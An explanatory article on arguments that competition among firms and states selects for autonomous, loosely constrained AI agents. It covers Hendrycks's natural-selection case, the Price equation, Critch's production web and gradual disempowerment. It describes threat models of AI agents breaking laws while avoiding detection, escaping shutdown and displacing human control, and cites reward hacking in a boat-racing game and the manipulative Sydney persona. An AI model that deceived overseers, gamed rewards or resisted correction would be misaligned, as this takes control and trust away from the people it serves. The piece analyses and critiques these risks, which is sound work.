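# Natural-selection arguments that economic competition favors autonomous AI agents over humans

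## How natural selection works outside biology

Natural selection is the process by which the kinds of thing that spread faster come to make up a larger part of a population. Charles Darwin published the theory in 1859 to explain plants and animals, but the reasoning does not depend on anything being alive, and people have since applied it to languages, ideas, firms and software. Some writers now apply it to artificial intelligence, asking whether competition between companies or states can spread AI systems that nobody would choose. A company might prefer a cautious system but still run a reckless one because its rivals run reckless ones and take its customers.

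The systems in question are mostly AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and act through software or machines. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks imagines an agent that produces a company's advertising. At first the staff describe the ads they want in detail, but after a good year they find it quicker to ask for a new campaign modeled on past successes. Later they may give the agent access to a bank account or let it hire people. Each of these steps raises the agent's autonomy, which is how much it decides and does without a person's approval. A constraint is a limit on what the agent may do, such as "don't break the law". Hendrycks suggests that a less scrupulous company might substitute "don't get caught breaking the law". Autonomy and constraint can vary separately, since an agent could run the whole campaign alone without ever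 lying, or lie in every ad even when a manager has to approve each one.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Biologists often list three requirements for natural selection, following the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population must differ, the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. Writers on AI call these conditions variation, differential fitness and retention.

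Selection requires variation, differences in how fast variants spread, and inheritance. If the agents in a market are all alike, no kind can gain on another. If they differ but spread at the same rate, the mix stays the same. If each new generation inherits nothing from the last, any gain disappears immediately.

Natural selection does not require genes. Lewontin pointed out that its principles do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of chromosomes or because of culture. Selection also does not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster.

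Natural selection can occur without cells. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put the building blocks of RNA in a test tube with a copying enzyme, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. Occasional copying errors produced mutants, and under some conditions the mutants copied faster than the original and took over the mixture. With a chemical in the tube that hinders RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on the chemical.

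The conditions for natural selection do not include intentions either. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated a population of competing laboratories. According to *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023), they found that incentives to publish more can lower the quality of research and raise the rate of false discoveries, whatever individual researchers intend. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* explains the mechanism. If universities hire and promote people who publish a lot, careless work is faster to publish, and successful scientists pass on their methods, then methods get worse even if no scientist decides to cut corners.

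AI systems could meet the conditions in the same way. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) note that lines of AI models replicate when companies deploy them, vary through training, and compete for computing resources, capital and attention. They add that no system has to intend to reproduce. Retention is perhaps the least obvious of the three conditions for software, since developers sometimes train a new model from scratch. Hendrycks answers that developers still reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before, and that retention requires only some resemblance between one version and the next.

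Still, the conditions are easy to meet. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith reads Lewontin's statement to mean that if a population has these properties, it will evolve. Boudry and Friederich add in *The Selfish Machine* that populations can meet the conditions to very different degrees. Dogs in a kennel meet them as well as animals in a jungle do, even though a breeder decides which dogs have puppies.

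### Fitness and merit

"Fitness" here means only the rate at which a kind of system, practice or organization spreads, whether or not the spread is good for anyone. The word causes most of the confusion because in ordinary speech it suggests health or quality.

Cancer shows how much fitness in the evolutionary sense can differ from fitness in the everyday sense. Lewontin counts tumor growth as natural selection among the cells of a body. Some cell types lose the normal check on their division, reproduce very fast and crowd out the rest, which makes them the fittest cells in the patient. On this description, radiation and chemotherapy work by changing the environment so that dividing cells become less fit.

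Commercial products offer milder cases. Hendrycks observes that people are more likely to adopt a product if it is useful or merely appears useful. He also discusses web browsers. Google's Chrome spread because it added features that users liked. Microsoft's Internet Explorer, before its decline, held its position partly because some websites required it and Microsoft kept users from removing it. Both browsers were fit in their day, but only Chrome was fit mainly because people thought it was good. Economists speak of market selection when profitable firms grow and the others shrink, close or imitate them. They likewise have to distinguish profit from public benefit.

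Selection can also favor a trait at one level and work against it at another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mold *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles inside the cell multiply at the expense of normal ones. Cells left with only abnormal particles die. Selection among particles favors the mutant, selection among whole organisms works against it, and the two balance. An AI practice could similarly spread easily from department to department and ruin the companies that take it furthest. Whether selection favored the practice would then depend on whether one was counting departments or companies.

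### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project before he turned to evolutionary theory, found a way in the early 1970s to write all this as a single formula. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The left side is the change in the average value of a trait z from one generation to the next. On the right, w is relative fitness, the growth rate of an individual's line divided by the population's average growth rate. Δz is the difference between an individual's trait value and that of its successors.

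The first term of the Price equation, the covariance of fitness and trait, is the part of the change due to selection. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait spread faster than average. The second term is the fitness-weighted average of changes in the trait between parent and offspring. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, describes it as everything beyond selection. For AI agents, it would include copying errors, retraining, and any deliberate redesign between versions.

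As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that half of the agents working in an industry are highly autonomous and half are not. Each round, the highly autonomous group grows by 20% and the other group by 5%. Successors are exactly like their predecessors.

If a population starts with 50 highly autonomous agents and 50 others, after one round it has 60 highly autonomous agents and 52.5 others, or 112.5 in total. The highly autonomous share has risen from 50% to 53.3% (60/112.5).

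The Price equation gives the same answer. Let z be 1 for a highly autonomous agent and 0 for any other, so that the average of z is the autonomous share. The population as a whole grew by a factor of 1.125. Relative fitness is therefore 1.20/1.125, or about 1.067, for the autonomous agents and 1.05/1.125, or about 0.933, for the rest. A covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, and relative fitness always averages 1:

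Cov(w, z) = (0.5 × 1.067) − (1 × 0.5) = 0.033

That is the rise of 3.3 percentage points. The second term is zero, because the copies are faithful.

If the growth rates stay the same, the ratio of autonomous to other agents rises by a factor of 1.20/1.05 every round. The autonomous share reaches about 66% after five rounds, 79% after ten and 93.5% after twenty. By then it is growing by less than a percentage point a round. Gardner also writes the selection term as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. This form explains the slowdown, because little variance remains when nearly all the agents are of one kind.

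The less autonomous agents never decline in number, so someone who tracked only their count would have called them a success. After twenty rounds there are more than two and a half times as many of them as at the start, but their share of the population has fallen from half to about a fifteenth.

Suppose instead that one in ten successors of highly autonomous agents is less autonomous, perhaps because a scare led some managers to restore the approval steps. The selection term is still +0.033, but the second term is now 0.5 × 1.067 × (−0.1), or −0.053. The autonomous share falls to 48% in the first round, even though autonomous agents still spread faster than less autonomous ones. If nothing else changes, the share keeps falling until it settles at 20%.

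The second term can therefore reverse the result, and there is no general reason to expect it to be small. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) argues that where human traditions look well designed, biases in how people pass them on may explain more than selection among the traditions does. This seems even more likely for AI systems, because engineers deliberately change them between versions. Those changes can strengthen the effect of selection, as when engineers copy a successful rival, or weaken it, as when managers restore requirements for human approval.

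Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the formal basis for extending Darwinian reasoning beyond biology, and he is right that it is general. Price himself wrote that his mathematics covered "selection in general". But the equation is this general because it follows from definitions alone, and critics including the biologist Martin Nowak and the theorist Matthijs van Veelen have called it a tautology, comparable to the footballer's advice that one wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Frank and Gardner both defend it, but not as a forecast. Gardner argues that it defines selection and separates it from everything else, while Frank grants that in its abstract form it lacks the information to follow a population through many rounds. The twenty-round figure above needed a further assumption, that the rates of 20% and 5% would stay constant. Whether they would, and whether autonomous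 agents grow faster in the first place, are empirical questions that the equation can't settle.

A positive covariance between autonomy and growth also doesn't show that autonomy caused the growth. If rich companies bought the most autonomous agents but would have expanded anyway, the first term would be positive even though autonomy had contributed nothing to growth. Hendrycks's appendix gives a more exact version of Lewontin's conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith, that excludes such cases by requiring that the trait itself cause part of the covariance. This condition is harder to check.

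### The idea before 2023

The idea that machines might evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the subject, identifies an 1860 passage by Asa Gray as perhaps the first published comparison between biological and technological evolution. In 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer, signed "Cellarius". Butler had already worked out most of the modern argument. He wrote that "subservience to the use of man" plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants, and that people build their own successors by improving the machines that serve them.

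Butler expected the machines to treat people without cruelty, probably about as well as people treat horses and dogs, because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people's servitude to them had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not involve progress toward perfection, but Boudry and Friederich complain that many of the early predictions mistakenly pictured evolution as a climb toward it, with machines as the next step.

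In *Artificial Life*, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1991) predicted that organisms designed by humans would emerge within fifty to a hundred years, and thought economic incentives made this unavoidable. They expected these organisms to evolve differently from animals. A giraffe that stretches its neck does not have longer-necked calves, but a designer who improves a car can add the improvement to the blueprint. This inheritance of acquired traits is called Lamarckian, after the naturalist who wrongly believed it occurred in animals, and it makes change much faster. Farmer and Belin thought people would at first do the redesigning for commercial purposes, to the benefit of both people and machines, but that control over the designs might later pass to the machines themselves. They also warned that once armies had self-reproducing weapons, an agreement to dismantle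 them might come too late.

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organization but gradually eliminates everything people care about, possibly including consciousness. If play, art or inner experience is a net disadvantage in competition, minds without it will spread. Bostrom argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be global control strong enough to change which kinds of mind have the advantage. In 2023, Hendrycks tied the subject to Lewontin's conditions and to the companies and armed forces already competing to use AI.

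## The argument that competition favors autonomous AI

Hendrycks opens his case with two invented stories. In the optimistic one, OpenMind, a well-funded laboratory, finds a simple algorithm that can learn any task at least as well as a person. Its researchers are trustworthy and have thought hard about safety, and they price the algorithm low enough that others have little reason to build a rival. Nearly all advanced AI then has the character that a few careful people wanted. Hendrycks thinks this highly improbable. In the less optimistic story, many companies adapt AI to their own purposes, and its character depends on which systems they keep using and copying.

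In the more pessimistic scenario, people give up control gradually, without ever deciding to. At first, overseers check what the AI produces. After months or years with nothing to correct, the company drops the checks to save time. It also gives the agent vaguer instructions and more power, as with the advertising agent described earlier, and may even give it authority over other AI agents. Companies and countries that resist these changes fall behind those that adopt them.

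Each of these decisions looks sensible by itself, which is much of why the story is persuasive. But the agent's clean record is weaker evidence than the company takes it to be, because the agent earned it on narrow tasks with a person watching, and the company then relies on it for broad tasks with nobody watching. A careful competitor might notice the difference, but Hendrycks assumes that it would also be slower.

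Users in the story also choose how scrupulous their agents should be. An agent under the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", and Hendrycks imagines an even looser rule that lets the agent risk getting caught if the profits cover the fines. The looser agent can behave like the strict one nearly all the time and do better on the few occasions when an undetected crime is profitable. This is because the best choice from a long list can't be worse than the best choice from a shorter list contained in it. But this assumes that everyone else treats the two agents alike, and customers or insurers who can tell them apart may not.

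Hendrycks sums up the traits he expects to spread as selfishness. A selfish AI behaves in ways that spread the system or its likeness at people's expense, with or without intent. He compares it to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. The fluke does this without a plan, and an AI wouldn't need one either. If a company runs two systems, one easy to switch off and the other tied into daily operations, it is more likely to switch off the first over the years. The second is therefore more likely to survive, although neither system did anything to protect itself.

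Late in the story, AIs begin to design other AIs, and people lose their influence over the next generation. Hendrycks calls the story speculative and far from certain.

### Six premises

The paper divides the argument into two parts. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Both parts bundle together claims that could be true or false separately. Spelled out, the argument needs six premises:

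1. AI systems vary, people or machines copy them, and some kinds spread faster than others.
2. Competition shrinks the firms and states that lag behind.
3. Giving an AI agent more autonomy gives its user an edge.
4. Giving it weaker constraints also gives its user an edge.
5. The kinds of AI that spread work against people, even while people do the choosing.
6. No participant, and no group of participants, can change the terms of the competition.

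The premise about lagging firms matters because Hendrycks wants to explain why people adopt a practice they dislike. His explanation requires that people who hold out lose something they can't do without, such as their customers or their independence. Selection alone doesn't guarantee such a loss, since it can occur without anyone shrinking. In the previous section's worked example, the less autonomous agents lost share while their number kept growing, and a company in that position might be content.

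Autonomy and constraint need separate premises because the evidence could support one and not the other. A trading firm might earn a great deal from an agent that acts faster than a manager could approve its decisions, and nothing from one that lies to regulators. If autonomy is profitable and lawbreaking isn't, competition would fill the economy with fast, independent and fairly honest machines. That world would be strange and perhaps dangerous, but it would differ from the one in the story.

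Even if loosely constrained agents spread, they may not cause harm. Boudry and Friederich mainly criticize the inference from spread to harm, because people who choose which systems to copy could choose gentle ones.

Hendrycks is least committed to the last premise. He compares competing developers to fishers who each know that the stock is collapsing but keep fishing, because one boat's restraint saves almost nothing. He also imagines a war in which leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, and a 100% chance of defeat if they hold back while the enemy doesn't. Rational leaders might accept the 10% risk. But the 100% figure applies only if the enemy doesn't hold back, so an agreement that both sides could verify would change the calculation. Hendrycks grants that unprecedented coordination could prevent the struggle altogether, and he proposes remedies, so he is forecasting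 what happens if nobody manages to intervene.

### Whether AI systems vary, copy and spread

The first premise is the safest of the six. Developers sell many different models, customers adapt them to their own needs, and some models win far more users than others. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside point out in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that developers already build new models on their most successful old ones, and that rivals imitate them.

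Hendrycks's further reasons to expect variety are weaker. He calls it an iron law that a group of AI systems is more accurate than a single one, and cites Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. The theorem assumes that each juror is right more often than wrong and that jurors err independently. Twelve copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a company would gain little from polling them, though it might gain from polling twelve different models. The company therefore has a reason to want variety, but a market with a few dominant suppliers may not provide it.

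For selection to make AI less constrained, agents must also differ in how constrained they are. Variation in price or writing style alone is not enough.

Inheritance is the part of the premise that needs the most care. In lecture slides on the argument, Hendrycks lists three ways in which one AI can resemble an earlier one: copying, such as downloading a model and running it; modification, which includes retraining a model or building a new one from an old architecture and old data; and imitation of another AI's behavior. These methods preserve different things. A downloaded model keeps its trained habits but not the instructions its previous owner gave it. An architecture can pass on speed and accuracy but carries almost no information about whether the resulting agent will deceive its owner. If selfishness comes from the instructions and developers mainly pass on architectures, AI can evolve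 quickly in other respects while selfishness hardly accumulates.

Hendrycks concedes that the three conditions, even if met, do not determine how strong selection will be. He writes that this depends on how rapidly AIs adapt, how many different ones there are, and how intense economic or international competition becomes. He considers strong selection pressure plausible. He also presents this as an advantage of his argument, since he thinks it leaves only the strength of the danger uncertain, whereas other arguments about AI risk leave open whether a danger will arise.

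The strength of selection can decide the direction of change as well as its speed. In the previous section's invented industry, autonomous agents grew by 20% a round and the others by 5%, and the autonomous share reached 79% in ten rounds. If autonomous agents grow by only 6% a round, reaching that share takes about 141 rounds. Now suppose again that one in ten successors of autonomous agents is less autonomous. With 20% growth, the autonomous share settled at a fifth. With 6% growth, the autonomous group multiplies by 1.06 × 0.9, or 0.954, each round, while the other group multiplies by at least 1.05. The autonomous share then falls toward zero, even though selection favors autonomy in every round.

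How long 141 rounds would take depends on what counts as a round. They would take 141 years if each round is an annual budget, but less than a day if AI systems redesign one another every few minutes. Hendrycks therefore counts generations rather than years. He expects people to eventually leave nearly everything to AIs, so that competition moves at machine speed. Until then, even a developer that produces a thousand versions in an afternoon has to wait weeks or months for customers to show which they prefer.

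### What is copied and what competes

So far, "AI systems" has referred to several different things. When a shipping company prospers with an AI agent, at least five of them might be spreading, and they don't spread together.

| Unit | How it varies | How copies or likenesses arise | Sign of spread |
|--|--|--|--|
| Model | Training, data, size | A developer runs more copies or builds a successor from it | More copies in use, more descendants |
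| Prompt (the written instructions an agent works under) | Goals and constraints | Users reuse, adapt or reinvent it | More agents working under it |
| Work practice | Which decisions need a person's approval | Managers imitate other departments or firms | More workplaces organized this way |
| Firm | Products, costs, staff, suppliers | It expands, or others model themselves on it | A larger share of the market |
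| State | Laws, armed forces, administration | Other governments imitate it | More power relative to rivals |

Suppose that ten insurers of equal size all rent the same model. Five of them let it pay claims without approval, and those five double their business while the other five don't grow. Paying without approval now covers two thirds of the total business, up from half. Competition has favored that practice, but it could not have favored one model over another, because all ten insurers used the same one.

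If the developer learns that its fastest-growing customers dislike approval requests, it may train the next version of the model to ask less often. Hendrycks's argument needs this kind of link between customers' preferences and the model's behavior, and the link is plausible. But it depends on a decision by the developer, who may also consider other things, such as a lawsuit from one of the insurers that kept approval.

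A firm can also succeed while running fewer AIs. Suppose a freight company replaces its 100 agents with a newer model, each copy of which does ten times the work. If business then grows by half, the company needs only 15 agents. The new model has gained a customer, but the number of agents running has fallen by 85%. Whether AI has become "fitter" depends on whether one counts running agents, tasks or revenue.

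Hendrycks writes that agents improve their fitness by using more free energy or by having their information occupy more space and time. By this measure, a forgotten program on a million hard disks may be fitter than the one system that runs a central bank. Yet his conclusion is about the most influential AI agents, not the most numerous. Reaching it requires a link between the number of copies and influence, which the three conditions for natural selection don't provide.

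The examples also move between units. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the history of two companies to show that people have only nominal influence over which AIs succeed. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money and keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which later became convinced that it too had to commercialize. This is decent evidence that competition changes what companies do. But neither company died out or reproduced. They changed their own policies, which in terms of the Price equation is change within a line, not selection between lines. And because these were policies of the companies, any conclusion about the character of their models needs a further argument.

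Their better example is recommendation algorithms, which pick what a user of a streaming service or social network sees next. A platform tries several algorithms, keeps and refines the one that holds users' attention longest, and drops the rest. Here the unit of selection is clear, the algorithms are actually copied, and the trait that spreads can harm the users who unwittingly select it.

Hendrycks also sees a sign in the history of AI research that competition has been eroding safety. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching over 200 million moves a second according to rules that engineers could read. Some twenty years later, AlphaZero learned by playing millions of games and could have beaten Deep Blue easily, but how it chose a move was much harder to inspect. The research method spread because it worked, which shows that people will give up transparency for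 performance. It provides little evidence about law-abidingness, since neither program had any opportunity to break the law.

The unit that matters most to the story, the instruction not to get caught, is hard to copy because it is secret. Rivals can see a competitor's profits but not the instruction behind them, and if they could see it, perhaps a prosecutor could too. Such an instruction would have to spread through the growth of firms that use it, through several managers thinking of it independently, or through agents learning the behavior from results without anyone writing it down. Hendrycks worries most about the last of these, which requires no imitation between firms.

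None of this refutes the argument, because a firm's success can still make its AI more common. It does so when the growing firm buys more copies of its agent, its rivals switch to the same model, and the developer bases the next model on it. But anyone who says that "AI" is winning should be able to specify whether they mean that there are more copies, more firms using the model, or more later models based on it.

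### Replacing workers and taking control

The title of Hendrycks's paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, can mean that AI could replace people in tasks or that it could displace them from control over what happens.

A caption in Hendrycks's paper presents automation as an indicator that natural selection favors AIs over humans. In that sense, the paper's title is already true wherever a company uses software for work that people once did. But people and AI systems aren't two variants in one population, as fast and slow strains of bacteria are. A translator who loses her job to a machine remains part of the human population, and so do her children. Automation shrinks people's share of the tasks, so the population undergoing selection consists of ways of doing the work.

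Machines can replace workers without taking control away from people. Hendrycks tells the legend of John Henry, who beat a steam-powered drill in a race into a mountainside and died of the effort. Drills eventually replaced workers like him, but people still ran the railroad. Hendrycks also compares AI to industrial looms, which put hand weavers out of work but left the mill owners in charge. People can also lose control while keeping their jobs. A hospital could keep every doctor and nurse while an AI decides which patients they see, how long they spend with each, and which wards get money.

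His definition of selfishness makes the difference easy to miss. By that definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless has often behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a person. A dishwasher that replaces a kitchen porter is selfish too. If automation is sometimes profitable, it follows easily that competition favors selfish AI in this sense. But the frightening conclusion is about AI that deceives its overseers, resists being switched off and gathers power, and evidence of automation doesn't support it.

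AI that takes over people's jobs could also take control from them in several ways. Some jobs consist of making decisions, so an AI that replaces a chief executive also gains a good deal of control. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a slower route they call enfeeblement, in which people who no longer do a kind of work stop learning how to do it and then can't judge the machines that do. And once AI is part of a power grid, few people will accept the drawbacks of keeping it easy to switch off. But AI could also replace many workers who have little authority while owners and governments keep control, in which case those workers would lose out to other people rather than to AI.

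### Critch's production web

Two years before Hendrycks, AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) described how competition might shut people out, without appealing to natural selection. In his main story, technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms. Managers find that it can do almost all of their job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms trade mostly with each other because they are quicker, and between them they cover mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing. Critch calls this network a production web, and it eventually needs nothing from anyone outside it.

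For a long while, goods are cheap and plentiful, so the public has little to complain about and it is hard to show in court that the companies are harming consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The web gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

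Critch then retells the story with engineers automating their own jobs before managers do, and once more with banks that automate to keep pace and regulators who demand detailed reports. In the version with active regulators, countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. His main point is that the ending is the same in every version. He calls such a sequence a robust agent-agnostic process, because it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it may be easier to talk the whole group out of dinner than to talk one member out of it.

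Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, said in a comment under the name tkgilbert that the explanation should refer to roles in a market more than to particular firms. That means asking whether there are monopolies or unions and where regulation fits in. The choice of explanation affects which remedies people pursue. Critch wants both to give each AI or company better aims, as someone who blames particular agents would, and to reduce the pressure to produce, as someone who blames the process would.

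Critch's account relies less on biology than Hendrycks's. It holds even if AIs don't inherit traits from one another, as long as slow firms lose to fast ones and nobody can stop the competition. It also doesn't assume that agents break the law, since the firms in the web are only trying to produce as much as they can.

The competitive pressure Critch describes eliminates slow firms, which aren't necessarily the ones that serve people. A fully automated company could be as fast as any other and still give its profits to shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive. Something besides this pressure must make companies' aims drift from their owners' interests. Critch's explanation is that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that someone tuned for productive results. That is a problem with training, and competition makes it worse mainly by leaving little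 time to fix it.

Critch's stories illustrate what he means by robustness but are not evidence of it, because he varied the order of events and kept the ending the same. He notes that competition has sometimes raised standards as well as lowered them, and that industries differ. He also thinks some robust processes protect people.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument about competitive pressure from firms to culture and states. They think large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because institutions need people. Labor receives about 60% of US national income and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, so little economic activity would remain without human workers and customers.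 If AI does the work, institutions will depend less on people and may have less incentive to look after them.

Their argument about markets closely follows Hendrycks's. They argue that firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that give AI substantial control over investment, supply and staffing. Investors favor businesses whose labor can be copied for the price of computing power. People stop training for jobs they expect to lose to AI, which makes AI replacements more necessary.

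Their account of culture is more explicitly evolutionary. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, and some spread by exploiting their hosts. The harm they could do has been limited, because a custom that ruined its community tended to die out with it. If AI systems can create, pass on and consume ideas, a destructive ideology might no longer need living followers. The main example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes took on a moody and manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in Llama 3.1 405B. This pattern of behavior had passed from one company's model to another's without anyone copying a model. The harm was minor, and developers now usually adjust their products to prevent it.

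States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to an oil-funded state, which has less reason to respond to its citizens. Competition with other states pushes governments to automate defense and administration, and an automated police force has no officers who might refuse an order. Problems in one area can spread to others, as when companies that have profited from automation use the money to lobby against limits on it. A remedy in one area can also cause problems in another. If the state supports everyone who has lost work, people depend on the government's goodwill just when the state needs them less.

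This argument directly connects the replacement of workers to the loss of control, which Hendrycks's paper mostly doesn't do. People lose influence because others no longer need them. This could happen even if no AI were selfish in the strong sense or sought power, and every AI did exactly what its user asked. The outcome can be more or less severe. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people remain rich while a shrinking share of the economy involves them. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food.

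Being needed for work is only one source of influence. Retired people no longer work, but they still vote, own property and have families who care about them, and governments in many countries treat them with some respect. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that pensioners live in societies that still run on other people's work, so their example can't show what happens when nobody's work is needed. That is fair, but it also means their own prediction has no clear precedent. Oil states come closest, but people still run their armies and ministries.

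Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides toward disaster without serious opposition, as though people wouldn't notice, argue, organize or revolt. He calls the approach technologically deterministic and cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door and people still decide whether to walk through it. He expects conflict over AI to alter, reverse or break the trends, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

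This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and suggest measures that might help it, including required human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. They worry that resistance will weaken as companies and states gain money and tools of persuasion. Still, Jedlička is right that they explain at length why each obstacle might fail but hardly consider how strong the obstacles are now. His own case rests on historical comparisons that he calls mainly heuristic, so it gives reason to expect surprises but no way to predict their direction. A violent reaction against AI, for example, might slow its spread or persuade a frightened government to automate its police.

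### Instrumental convergence and flawed training

Some older arguments for expecting AI to become dangerous don't involve competition. One relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources and keep itself running, because both help it achieve that goal. Another is that training can go wrong. Hendrycks describes an AI that developers rewarded for its score in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle, hitting the same three targets, and outscored agents that completed the course, even though its boat crashed into others and caught fire.

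A table in Hendrycks's appendix contrasts the "Unreliable Training Causes Misalignment" view with his own evolutionary view. He presents the training view as concerned with a single AI in the leading laboratory's server room. This AI intends to disempower humanity, any flaw in its aims means doom, and safety requires one airtight solution. On the evolutionary view, many AIs act in the world, they can be selfish without intending anything, and some misalignment is inevitable, so the task is to reduce it by technical and social means. Hendrycks also replaces instrumental convergence with "fitness convergence", the idea that AIs come to share traits because those traits help them spread.

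The two kinds of convergence can lead to different predictions. A standard example in the older literature is an AI that takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. Hendrycks doubts that it would last long among rivals that lack such a senseless obsession. Hoarding power can also be a handicap, since an agent that spends its resources on offspring may leave more descendants than one that keeps everything for itself. He also notes that elephants evolve to be smaller where there are no predators.

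Two imaginary cases show how the selection argument differs from older worries about instrumental convergence and flawed training. In the first, one very capable AI is kept in a sealed laboratory, in a world with no other AI and no commercial pressure. The older worries still apply to it, but selection among AIs can't make it dangerous because there are no others to select from. In the second, training works perfectly, so every AI does exactly what its owner wants. That removes most of the older worries, but an owner can still want an agent that doesn't get caught, and if such owners prosper, such agents may spread.

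Outside these cases, the arguments overlap more than the table suggests. The agents Hendrycks describes seek power because it helps them achieve their goals, which is essentially instrumental convergence, and his slides describe deception and self-preservation as "instrumentally useful" for spreading information. He also claims that Lewontin's conditions make AI risk no longer speculative, but this is true only of the claim that some selection will occur. Whether selection will favor deceptive agents is as speculative as anything in the table's other column.

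The arguments also support each other, because faulty training can produce the variants and competition can determine which of them spread. Few people would buy a boat that goes in circles and catches fire, because the flaw is obvious, but a great many could buy an agent whose flaw is hidden and improves its measured results.

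## Whether competition removes firms and states that lag

The second premise is that competition shrinks the firms and states that lag. Economists have disagreed about a more general version of it since 1950, and political scientists have a similar disagreement about states.

### Alchian and Friedman

Economics textbooks of the 1940s assumed that a firm picks whichever action will earn it the most. Critics replied that managers can't know which action that is. Armen Alchian agreed with the critics but thought economists could still predict a good deal. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he argued that a firm's survival depends on making a profit, whatever its managers intended.

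The economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be, even though none of the travelers planned a route. If the gas supplies move to a different road, the traffic will move there too.

Another of Alchian's examples is closer to automation. Wages rise, and every employer tells a surveyor that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. The firms that already used more machinery and less labor now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm becomes more mechanized without anyone having to decide to mechanize.

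He sets a low standard for survival. A firm needs to make a profit, which it can do by outperforming its actual competitors, and he compares this to a race that someone wins even if all the runners loaf. A firm without AI agents is therefore safe until a rival adopts them and gains enough to push the firm into losses.

Alchian also gave luck a large role. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. So a company that has prospered for years while running reckless AI agents may just have been lucky, and an observer can't tell without knowing how many companies tried the same thing. Alchian thought the more uncertain the world is, the more often profits go to the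 bold and lucky instead of the careful.

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that natural selection among firms supports the assumption that they maximize profits, because firms that behave very differently won't last. He saw little point in asking businessmen how they make decisions, and compared it to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. If he is right, a firm can't pass up a profitable practice for long, however good its reasons, whereas in Alchian's version of the argument it has more freedom to do so.

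### Penrose, Winter and routines

The economist Edith Penrose answered Alchian in a 1952 article on biological analogies. Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* reports her objection that such analogies leave out what people want and decide, although the search for profit is central to any explanation of what firms do. But Alchian never denied that managers have purposes. He left those purposes out at first to see how much he could explain without them, and then put them back.

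Penrose also objected that the analogy makes the growth of firms look natural, even inevitable, which draws attention away from ethics and public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest". The Supreme Court broke up Rockefeller's Standard Oil in 1911, so the outcome depended on rules that people could change. Penrose's objection applies to anyone who treats the spread of AI as a law of nature, but Hendrycks mostly doesn't. Levallois adds that Penrose spoke more warmly of evolutionary economics late in life.

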